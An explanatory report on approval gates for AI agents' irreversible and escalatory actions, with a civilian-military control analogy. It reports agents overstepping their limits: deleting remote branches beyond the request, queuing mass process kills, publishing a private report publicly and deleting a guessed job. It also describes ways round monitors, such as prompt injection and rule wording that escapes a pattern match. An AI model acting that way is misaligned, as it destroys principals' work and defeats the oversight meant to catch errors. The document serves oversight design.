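# Requiring human approval for an AI agent's irreversible and escalatory actions, compared with civilian control of military operations

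## What does it mean to limit an agent's autonomy action by action?

An AI agent works towards a goal by using tools to do things like read files, run commands and send messages, and it chooses many of the steps itself. Companies that build or deploy agents commonly let them take routine steps alone but require a person's approval for steps that nobody can undo, that cost a lot, or that people outside the company will notice. Governments have long faced a similar choice with their armed forces. Elected civilians have authority over officers who know more about fighting, and they must decide which military decisions to make themselves and which to leave to the officers. In both settings, a supervisor with limited time oversees a subordinate that is often better at the task, and must choose which decisions need attention.

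### One job, four steps

Suppose a software company asks an agent to tidy its code repository and then tell customers about a product change. The agent reads the files, edits a draft of the announcement, deletes an old branch (a parallel line of work that engineers set aside months ago) from the shared server, and emails the announcement to four thousand customers. The model and the instructions stay the same throughout, but an error has very different results at each step. Misreading a file wastes a few seconds, and a clumsy draft stays in a folder until someone corrects it. Deleting the branch destroys an engineer's unfinished work if the branch held the only copy. A second email can correct the announcement, but customers will already have read the first.

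*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case similar to this deletion, adapted from the internal incident log of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells the programming agent Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent took a vague request further than the user had authorised, though nothing had hijacked it.

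A single approval setting for the whole agent works badly. If a person must approve everything, the agent stops at every file it opens. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) examined recordings of 1,209 harmless test runs in which an agent took 8,761 actions. A person confirming each action would have answered about seven requests per run, compared with about 1.6 under a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Those were short benchmark tasks with an older model. Agents in commercial use can run for hours, sometimes several at once, and according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, reviewing every command then becomes the bottleneck.

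Most of that reviewing would also go to steps that hardly need it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of actions that customers' agents took through the company's public programming interface, estimated that 0.8% were apparently irreversible. At that rate, a person who had to approve every action would answer about 125 requests for each irreversible one. The figure is uncertain because Claude labelled the actions, judging each in isolation, and nearly half the traffic was software engineering. Even if the true share were several times higher, most requests would still be harmless.

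Switching approval off restores the agent's speed but leaves the deletion and the email unchecked. Asking for approval less often, at random, is hardly better, because a person who looked at one action in ten would miss the customer email nine times out of ten. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises against reviewing either everything or nothing, partly because people who must review everything start to approve by reflex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes requiring human decisions at points chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The supervisor then needs terms for sorting actions in advance.

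### The parts of an approval rule

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an *agent*. Anthropic's study of autonomy uses the working definition of an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. This definition suits questions about approval because a model's output starts to change things when the model uses a tool.

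A *tool call* is one action that the agent proposes or takes, including details such as which branch a command runs on or which addresses a message goes to. These details can matter more than the tool. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, but using the same command to upload it to a public repository may leak the company's work. A single rule for all uploads would be too strict for the private repository or too lax for the public one. Claude Code's automatic checker therefore examines the destination before the upload runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

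The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts, here the software company. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and for whom it acts. The four thousand customers are third parties, whose interests count but who don't give the agent orders. Some of the harm from a misleading email would fall on them, but nobody asks for their approval, so whoever approves the email is partly deciding on their behalf.

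An *approval gate* is a rule that holds a tool call until a human, or a checker appointed by the principal, allows it. The checker may be an AI model. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common design. The system compares the call first with a list of forbidden actions, then with a list of permitted ones, and sends any call that matches neither list to a person.

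A *tier* is a class of actions that share one rule. Four tiers cover most designs: allowed, allowed with notice, approval needed, and forbidden. The notice tier is the least obvious of them. In the example that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the agent saves an email to the user's drafts folder, a notification appears without interrupting anything, and the user has perhaps thirty seconds to cancel. A company could sort the repository job like this:

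| Step | Can the company undo it? | Loss if it is wrong | Do outsiders notice? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files | Nothing to undo | Seconds | No | Allowed |
| Edit the draft | Yes, from the earlier version | Minutes | No | Allowed with notice |
| Delete the remote branch | Only if another copy exists | Possibly weeks of work | No | Approval needed |
| Email the customers | No, though it can send a correction | Confusion and lost trust | Yes | Approval needed |

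None of the four steps belongs in the forbidden tier, which would include actions such as posting the company's passwords on a public website. The assignments could be argued differently, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task, tool and policy.

Instead of adding a gate, the company could restrict the agent by taking away its email tool. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to act. Removing the tool shrinks the action-space, so the agent cannot finish the job. A gate limits autonomy by keeping the action available but giving someone else the final decision. It does not make the action itself safer, since the branch is still lost if a manager approves the wrong deletion. Whether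 anyone can undo an action depends on the tool and how difficult recovery is in practice, whoever authorised it, a point that *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats as critical.

### Irreversible, costly, visible

The table has a column for each ground on which a company might require approval for an action. An action is *irreversible* when nobody can reverse its effects, or adequately compensate for them, with the means available. It is *costly* when it spends a great deal, or destroys a great deal if it is wrong. It is *externally visible* when people outside the principal's organisation can see it, receive it or feel its effects. The customer email is an easy case because it meets at least two of these descriptions, but an action can also meet only one.

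If an agent permanently erases last month's debugging logs from a test server and no copy exists, the action is irreversible, because no amount of money will recover the record of what happened on that server. But the action has little other significance, since the logs were probably worthless and nobody outside the company will ever know they existed.

Anthropic gives an example from its own systems of an action that could have been costly. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small units of running software, and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic reports that the automatic checker flagged the commands before they ran. Everything at stake was inside the company. Engineers can usually restart a training job from its last saved state, so the loss would probably have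 been limited to a large amount of computing time and labour.

A purely visible action is harder to find. An agent that posts the wrong maintenance hour on a public status page comes close. Customers see the error, but a correction ten minutes later repairs it with little effort. By contrast, in another of Anthropic's incidents, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude published the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Even if the page had been deleted, anyone who had found the report could still have remembered it or kept a copy. Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in their least recoverable class, even where the sender can delete the message. That would make the status notice irreversible too, but under the definition above it is not, because the correction is adequate compensation.

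Visibility and irreversibility often occur together, so practical guidance tends to merge them. IMDA lists sending communications, making payments and permanent deletion together as irreversible. AWS names financial transactions, data deletion and external communications as higher-risk operations, roughly one example for each ground.

It is still useful to separate the grounds for requiring human approval, because each has its own substitute for it. Making a backup before deleting the branch removes most of the reason to ask. A spending limit does the same for an agent that rents servers. Neither helps with the email, but the company might send it to ten customers first or hold it for an hour. If it can do neither, someone should probably read the email before it goes out. A company that knows only that an action is "high-risk" cannot tell which of these measures would let it stop requiring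 approval.

It also helps to distinguish the size of a harm from the chance of repairing it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for deciding how far to automate an action, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Reversibility does help in this way, but the cost can still be ruinous. Waghmare and Sufi make the corresponding point about *compensable* actions, which nobody can exactly undo but someone can make good at a bounded, known cost. Such an action may still harm people before the compensation arrives. For example, a supplier who receives a missing payment three weeks late may have missed a payroll in the meantime.

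*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also lists as criteria how much time is available for review, whether the result can be checked independently, and whether an adversary could tamper with the inputs. IMDA would also stop an agent that behaves unusually, for example by opening a database unrelated to its work. These criteria mainly concern how likely an action is to be wrong and whether a reviewer could tell in time, while the three grounds concern the consequences if a wrong action goes ahead.

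### The military comparison

Civilian leaders face the same problem on a larger scale when they choose which military decisions to keep and which to delegate. A defence minister cannot approve every patrol, and trying to would slow the army down and often lead to worse choices than the officers on the spot would make. But civilians are responsible for the war as a whole, including its aims, its limits and the risk of drawing in other states, and officers' skill in fighting does not give them authority over those matters. The political scientist Peter Feaver describes civilians as the principal and the armed forces as their agent, terms that also apply directly to people and AI systems. The armed forces are called the "military agent" below to avoid confusion with software.

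One hypothesis, which the following sections test, is that close control of a capable subordinate is worthwhile mainly when an action could widen the conflict. Civilian leaders would let officers choose which hill to take, but would decide themselves whether aircraft may pursue an enemy across a neutral border. For AI agents, this would mean requiring approval mainly for actions that could set off reactions the principal cannot contain. The military half of the hypothesis is inferred from a limited number of cases, none of which anyone can rerun with looser or tighter control, and its extension to software is an analogy. Deleting the branch in the repository job is a difficult case for the hypothesis, because it may destroy weeks of work but will provoke nobody.

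The word *escalation* can be confusing in this comparison because writers on AI agents use it to mean other things. AWS advises developers to set up "escalation paths" for approval requests that the first reviewer does not answer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* uses "escalation triggers" to mean conditions under which an agent stops and asks for human input. Anthropic writes that after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system will "escalate to the human", but the same article calls the branch deletion "scope escalation", meaning that the agent did more than it was asked. Here *escalation* always means the widening or intensifying of a conflict, and *referral* means passing a decision up to a human. A referral may prevent an escalation, for example when a lieutenant radios headquarters before firing across a border.

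## How do current agents decide which actions need approval?

A person, a fixed rule or a second AI model must allow or block a tool call before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode uses all three, and Anthropic has published the mode's rules and much of the reasoning behind them.

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most file edits, network requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Users approved almost every request, which suggested to Anthropic that many of them had stopped reading. In response, Anthropic developed auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that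 most of its Claude apps would follow the next week.

### A tool call's path through auto mode

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code manual, describes a fixed order of checks in which the first match decides what happens to an action. Claude Code first checks the action against rules written by the user or the company, which can allow it, forbid it or require the user's approval. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the *classifier*, a second model that reviews the action before it runs. This includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

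Project edits skip the classifier because a developer can inspect and reverse them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. This reasoning is weaker for files never committed to version control. Edits to some protected files still go to the classifier, even when a rule allows them.

Users' own rules created another gap, because many developers had grown tired of prompts and allowed every command that starts the Python interpreter. A Python script can delete files or send data anywhere, so such a rule would let the agent avoid review. Claude Code therefore suspends these broad permissions when auto mode begins and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run the project's tests.

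The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no to whether to block the action, and is told to block if in doubt. Most calls pass at this stage, so the check is usually quick and uses little compute. If the answer is yes, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and its second answer decides. The second stage clears most of the false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through. *Auto Mode*, from the manual of another programming agent, Qwen Code, describes a similar two-stage check.

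### What the classifier can and cannot see

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations because an agent can give persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as claiming that the user had implicitly agreed to it earlier. It also withholds the results of tool calls because a web page or file may contain *prompt injection* (hidden text meant to take control of the agent), which could mislead the classifier directly.

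Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Withholding results from the classifier makes some mistakes harder to detect. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job number in such a call by searching or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts through a channel the agent doesn't control. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether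 there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload is going to a public, private or trusted destination.

Claude can also hand part of a job to a *subagent*, a second agent that works under its instructions. In the subagent's session, those instructions take the place of a user's request, so anything Claude ordered seems to have the user's permission. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it is still clear that Claude chose it. It then reviews each of the subagent's actions, and reviews the work again at the end, when it can only attach a warning to the subagent's report.

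### Block rules and permission

When Anthropic first described the system, the classifier had more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- Destroying data or sending it outside, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch.
- Weakening security, for example by switching off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Crossing a boundary of trust, such as running code from an unknown source or searching for passwords that might work.
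- Avoiding review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to customers or altering jobs that the agent did not create.

The list has since grown, but it no longer blocks an agent from pushing changes directly to the main branch of the repository it is working in. The classifier still examines what those changes contain. Newer entries include merging code that no human has approved and deleting a folder when the command doesn't make clear which folder it is. The rules cover lost data, exposed secrets and harm to other people's systems, but none of the four groups deals with how an outsider might react to an action, which is the central concern in the military comparison.

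According to Anthropic, most block rules are *soft*, meaning a written exception or a clear instruction from the user can override them. *Hard* rules cannot be overridden this way. The built-in hard rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside party without authority. To do this anyway, a user must leave auto mode and either answer an ordinary approval prompt or run the command by hand. A company can also keep a separate list of commands that Claude Code blocks in every mode.

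The classifier interprets permission narrowly. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. To clear a soft block, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers that one action. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction, even if the agent concludes that it is time to push. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove a prohibition. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold.

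When the classifier blocks a call, the agent is told which rule applied and instructed to look for a safer method without working around the block. It often finds one without involving the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Claude Code originally ended unattended runs at this limit because there was no user to ask, but the current version keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue with what it can still do. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier fails to return a usable answer.

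### Other designs

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs in a *sandbox*, which limits which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask for permission. In the usual setting, it acts freely inside the sandbox and asks before going outside. The need for approval therefore depends on where an action takes effect, not on whether it can be undone. Codex could permanently delete an unsaved file in its workspace without asking, yet need permission to fetch a harmless web page.

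Either a person or a model can answer approval requests. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends starting with human approval for most tasks. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the alternative, in which a separate reviewer agent answers the same requests and the sandbox stays the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate reviewer. Training pushes the main agent to finish its task, so it may treat an approval request as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

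In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. The figures show how rarely the user was asked, but not how many of the 713 approvals were correct.

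OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can make read-only checks. The extra information could help it identify which job or branch a command refers to, but could also include text written by an attacker. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. These details date from spring 2026, and OpenAI released a newer version of the reviewer that summer.

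OpenAI's consumer products rely more on settings and on the agent's own training. OpenAI's *Beheerdersinstellingen beveiliging en naleving voor plugins en apps*, a help page for administrators, says that ChatGPT can be set to ask every time it uses a connected app, read without asking, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or, for some apps, do everything without asking. When OpenAI launched an agent that could operate a web browser in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to confirm with the user before any destructive or irreversible step, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. Training is a weaker safeguard than a gate, because the same model proposes the action and decides whether to ask. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, which predates the October change, instead has a fixed list for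 its browser extension. Even on a website the user has approved, Claude must ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

Amazon's guidance is for companies that build their own agents. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. A policy engine, which is a program that applies written rules, enforces the tiers from outside the agent. The company's security guidance, however, has a reviewer approve even low-risk changes, so a builder who follows both has to decide whether a routine, reversible edit needs approval.

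*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run a company's applications. The design assumes that an attacker has already taken full control of the agent, so every check has to work without the agent's cooperation. How much oversight an action needs depends on what it does and which system it affects. The agent may change a development system freely but must give notice when it changes a staging system, where engineers rehearse releases. It needs approval to change the production system that customers use. It also needs approval to delete anything in development or staging, and it may not delete anything in production. The agent can always propose a change for a human to review and merge later. The paper describes how such a system could work but reports no measurements of how well it does.

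Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* shows developers how to pause an agent's work, for months if necessary, until a human makes a decision. Its sample code sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after a day.

| Design | What triggers the gate | Who decides | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Most edits, commands and network requests | The user | The agent waits; an unattended run refuses the call |
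| Claude Code, auto mode | Calls that fixed rules and exemptions don't settle | A model, then the user after repeated blocks | With no verdict from the model, the call is blocked |
| Codex, ask for approval | An action that would leave the sandbox | The user | The agent stays paused |
| Codex, Auto-review | The same | A reviewer model | The agent learns that the review timed out, which is not a finding of danger |
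| AWS | A high-risk or irreversible action | A fixed rule sets the tier, then a person decides | A second reviewer decides, or a safe default applies, typically a block |
| Podala Narasimha | A direct change to production, or a deletion elsewhere | A fixed rule sets the tier, then a person decides | The call stays suspended |
| Cloudflare | A step that the developer has marked | A person | After a time limit, a manager takes over or the system rejects the request |

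In two rows of the table, a model usually gives the "approval". So even when a company says its agents need approval for risky actions, people may never look at most of those actions.

### Approving one exact call

An approval has to cover a specific action, whoever grants it. A manager who approves the restart of one service has not agreed to restart the whole cluster. Podala Narasimha's system holds the agent's call and shows the engineer the requester's identity, the reason, the exact details and a preview of the effect. It then ties the approval to a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the text of the tool and its arguments. If the agent changes the name of the service or the number of copies, the hash no longer matches and the approval is no longer valid. The approval also expires, so the agent cannot save it for later.

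In the paper's example, an alert reports errors in an online shop's checkout service. The agent reads the logs and proposes a restart. Because the service is in production, the gateway (the program that all the agent's tool calls pass through) suspends the request until the on-call engineer approves it. The cluster then checks the change against its own rules before carrying it out.

Codex does something similar when a user overrules its reviewer model. The override covers one retry of the exact action the reviewer refused. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if company policy puts that kind of action beyond the user's authority.

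People can save time by approving many actions at once. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. AWS permits standing approvals for routine work if each one names a specific command, kind of argument or resource. It advises against approvals that cover every future use of a tool, because they remove human oversight from that whole class of actions. A person who gives a standing approval must judge in advance how the agent will use it.

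Even when a fingerprint ties an approval to the exact wording of a call, what the call refers to can change before the agent acts. Suppose that at noon a manager approves the deletion of a branch, at one a colleague adds new work to it, and at two the agent deletes it. The call still matches the approval, so the deletion goes through. A short expiry time reduces the danger, and so does including the branch's latest version number in the call, so that the deletion fails if the branch has changed since.

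### How rules and models fail

A fixed rule applies exactly as written, even where its author overlooked something. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring human approval for commands beginning with "git push" won't match the same push if the agent puts an option between the two words. Rules can also be too strict by accident. Podala Narasimha's tier table lets an agent restart a service in a development system on its own, but the sample policy in the same paper has no clause for that case, so it refuses by default. The paper presents its policies as illustrations, and a test would soon expose this gap. Such gaps stay fixed once someone finds and corrects them.

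A model can recognise the push in either wording because it is instructed to judge what a command would do. If an agent writes a harmful command into a file and then runs the file, the classifier is meant to judge the file's contents. A model's mistakes are harder to predict, however. It may judge two similar requests differently, so passing a test on one gives less assurance about the other. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said gave permission. Anthropic tried to correct this with better instructions, but the changes did more harm than good.

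Designers disagree about whether fixed rules or a model should make the final decision. AWS wants fixed logic to set the risk tier, because a model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be tricked into calling a dangerous request safe. It allows a model's assessment only as an input that a fixed rule checks again. Claude Code uses fixed rules for clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions and lets a model decide the rest, while withholding much of the text that might deceive it. The AWS approach suits a company that can list its dangerous actions in advance. Such a list is difficult to make for a programming agent, because the agent can write a new command for almost any purpose.

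### The repository job under two designs

Suppose the user in the earlier example writes, "Tidy up the repository and let customers know about the change." In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent reads the files and edits the draft without any review. It then tries to delete the old branch from the shared server. The classifier should block the command, as Anthropic says it would in the real incident, because the request named no branch. The agent might then list the branches it wants to remove and let the user choose. If the user replies, "Delete the branch old-checkout on the server," the classifier would probably allow the deletion. But the user may not know that the branch holds the only copy of an engineer's work, and the classifier may not have that information either. Claude Code's check for unsaved changes covers the user's own machine, and if the agent compared the branches on the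 server, the classifier would not receive the result.

It is less certain whether the email would need approval. Anthropic's default list has no specific entry for mass email, though it restricts sensitive details in outgoing messages. The user asked the agent to tell customers, so the announcement might go to all four thousand without anyone reading the final text. The company can prevent this by setting its email connector to require approval, which sends the request to the user instead of the classifier.

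Under AWS's tiers, the user's wording doesn't affect whether an action needs approval. The agent can read without approval, and it can either edit the draft without approval or needs one reviewer to approve the edit, depending on which document the company follows. The deletion and the email both need approval from a person, who receives the agent's reasons, an assessment of the impact and a history of the job. A good assessment would include whether another copy of the branch exists, and the reviewer could correct a mistake in the announcement before it went out.

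That protection depends on the policy recognising deletions. In Git, the version-control system most programmers use, the command for deleting a branch from a server is a special form of push, which normally uploads changes. A policy that checks only for a tool called "delete" would treat this deletion as a routine upload.

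## How can a system tell whether an action can be undone?

Whether the company can get the deleted branch back depends on facts outside the command, such as whether another copy exists and who can reach it. A system can't determine these facts just by recognising the command as a deletion. To enforce a rule that requires approval for irreversible actions, it needs some way to establish them before the agent acts.

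### Returning to the starting point

A system can check whether the agent could put everything back as it found it, but this test has two flaws. Researchers have tried versions of it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains that the test ignores the amount of damage, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. The test also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one of the paper's toy worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized for that loss can earn more reward by taking the sushi off the belt.

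Their alternative, *relative reachability*, compares the world after an action with the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing at that step. For every possible state of the world, the program calculates how much harder that state has become to reach, and then averages the losses. Pushing a box into a corner produces a larger average loss than pushing it somewhere it can still move, because a stuck box puts many more states out of reach. The measure avoided both problems in small grid worlds, where a program can list every state, but nobody can list every state of a company's computer systems.

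*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposed learning from data which actions are reversible. If two events always happen in the same order, something irreversible probably lies between them. But learning this way takes many examples, and an agent may delete a particular database only once. For agents that use tools, researchers have mostly gone back to writing down in advance what it would take to recover from each kind of action.

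### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi published a scheme of this kind in November 2026, with five classes from R0 to R4. The examples below come from tools for Git and a small database. In Git, a *commit* is a saved version of the code, and programmers *stage* the changes they want in the next commit.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Show the staged changes | Act |
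| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Save a commit | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Create a database table | Ask, or act within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clear the staged changes | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Run a command that overwrites database records | Never act alone |

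A person can still authorise an action in R4. The overwriting command is in R4 because the tool makes each change final as soon as the command runs, and the old values are lost unless someone copied them first.

The line between R1 and R2 separates restoration from compensation. Deleting a newly created table usually returns the database to its earlier state, but for one type of table it leaves a small internal record behind. Most companies would accept that leftover, though it means the database is no longer exactly as it was. To count as restorable, an action has to meet three conditions:

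- A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the whole of the earlier state.
- The agent can write that state back with the access it already has, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An activity log may meet only the condition about records. For example, it can list exactly which customers lost access to their accounts, even if the agent lacks permission to restore that access and the customers have already noticed.

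The condition about outsiders explains why a backup can never undo a disclosure. A backup holds an earlier version of the company's own data, but a disclosure, such as the report Claude published on a code-sharing site, changes what other people know. Changing a leaked password limits the harm by making the old one useless, but there is no similar remedy for a customer's leaked home address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't let a company lower the class of a disclosure, however good its backups are.

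The scheme treats incidental notices differently. If moving a meeting also automatically emails the guests, the scheme rates the action by how easily someone can move the meeting back. A stricter reader could call the email a disclosure, and the scheme doesn't fully settle which notices count as disclosures.

Each tool starts in the class of its most serious possible action, and any tool the system doesn't recognise goes into R4. A rule can lower the class for a narrow form of the call that someone has identified as safe. This would help with the branch deletion that looks like an upload, because a push would keep its high class unless it matched a form known to be harmless. These rules must be written carefully, because a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data but can also call a function that changes it.

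### Labels that come with the tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools. Its developer can label each tool as read-only, destructive or open-world (dealing with things outside a closed system). A company that used these labels would not have to rate every tool itself, although the MCP specification warns against relying on labels from an untrusted source.

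Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of ratings for 536 tools on 20 servers and found comparable protocol labels for 481 of them. They converted the labels into ratings, with read-only tools as R0, other open-world tools as R4, destructive tools in a closed system as R3, and the rest as R1. The converted ratings differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether the agent needs approval. An agent following the labels would need approval for 41 tools that don't require it under the registry, and would not need it for 20 that do. Ten tools labeled read-only were rated R4 in the registry. No combination of labels converts to R2, because the protocol has no label for compensable actions.

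The registry is a draft that its authors prepared with AI assistance, so these comparisons don't show that the labels are wrong. Sufi reviewed 150 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches, and left two tools unrated. Only 75 of the other 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were stricter. Most ratings matched at the ends of the scale, where 28 of 34 tools stayed in R0 and 30 of 34 stayed in R4. But Sufi kept only one of the registry's 31 R1 tools in that class and moved the other 30 to stricter classes. In R1, an agent may change something without asking, so the ratings are least settled where a mistake would remove a person's chance to stop the action.

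Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A second, independent reviewer might have agreed with either set of ratings. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them.

### What the classes would have stopped

To see how the scheme would affect agent behaviour, Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs, all by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. An attack was present in 949 runs and succeeded in 47. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

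The read/write rule, which asks for approval only before writes, would have stopped 18 of the 29 harmful actions for approval. Waghmare and Sufi's system would have stopped all 29. In the 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have made 1,904 requests, only nine more than the 1,895 under the read/write rule.

The whole improvement came from treating web visits as actions that can disclose data. Once an agent has read any data, the system's session guard assigns to R4 every later action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because the address that the agent requests can carry private information to the site's owner. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the system caught 18 of the 29 actions with 1,891 requests, almost the same as the read/write rule. In these recordings, dividing writes into finer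 classes caught no additional attacks and saved hardly any requests.

The test also used recordings, with no live agent and no person answering requests. It therefore could not measure whether anyone would have refused a request, or whether a refusal would have changed what the agent did next.

### Saving a copy before acting

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a company that wants a backup to replace an approval must specify what the agent will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. The system must then confirm that the copy exists before the action runs. Otherwise, the action keeps its original class. Restoring a file undoes changes to that file, but it doesn't undo a payment or an automatic process that started when the file changed.

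In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev, who leads technology risk work at the consultancy PwC, recommends that a fixed script, rather than the agent, make critical changes such as database updates. The script can write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact operation that would reverse the change.

Saving copies would have barely reduced the number of requests in the recorded runs. Agents added text to files 59 times, and 15 of those additions met the conditions for a private copy. Only one of the 15 was in a harmless run, so the requests in harmless runs would have fallen from 1,904 to 1,903. A programming agent, which edits private files constantly, might gain more than the office and customer-service agents in these tests.

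### When undoing erases someone else's work

Suppose the agent makes a mistake while editing the product announcement, and an hour later a colleague corrects a price in another paragraph. If someone then restores the copy saved before the agent's edit, that removes the mistake but also the price correction. Waghmare and Sufi produced this result in every test file where a colleague had made a later change.

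They also tested two safer methods. One restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. The other merged the versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the colleague's. Merging worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, neither method could resolve the conflict, so both left the file for a person to fix.

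Undoing a commit in Git caused a similar problem. The agent saved a commit, and then a colleague saved another. The usual undo command goes back one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work was recoverable because the file was still on disk. In the database trial, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table destroyed the row but returned the database to exactly how it had been before the agent started, so a check comparing the database before and after would have found no difference.

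These trials were small. Waghmare and Sufi chose each situation to test a particular claim about recovery, ran most of them on two sample texts, and never had two people writing at the same time. The trials show that such losses can happen, but not how often. Some of these losses have a simple fix. A database script can be written to restore the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote, and in the trials this preserved every later edit.

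The same action can also be reversible on one machine and permanent on another. The researchers closed and reopened a browser tab that had unsaved text in a plain text box. The text returned in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. All three lost text in a richer editor. A rating for "close tab" therefore has to specify the browser and the kind of editor, or else default to irreversible.

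### Searching for a way back

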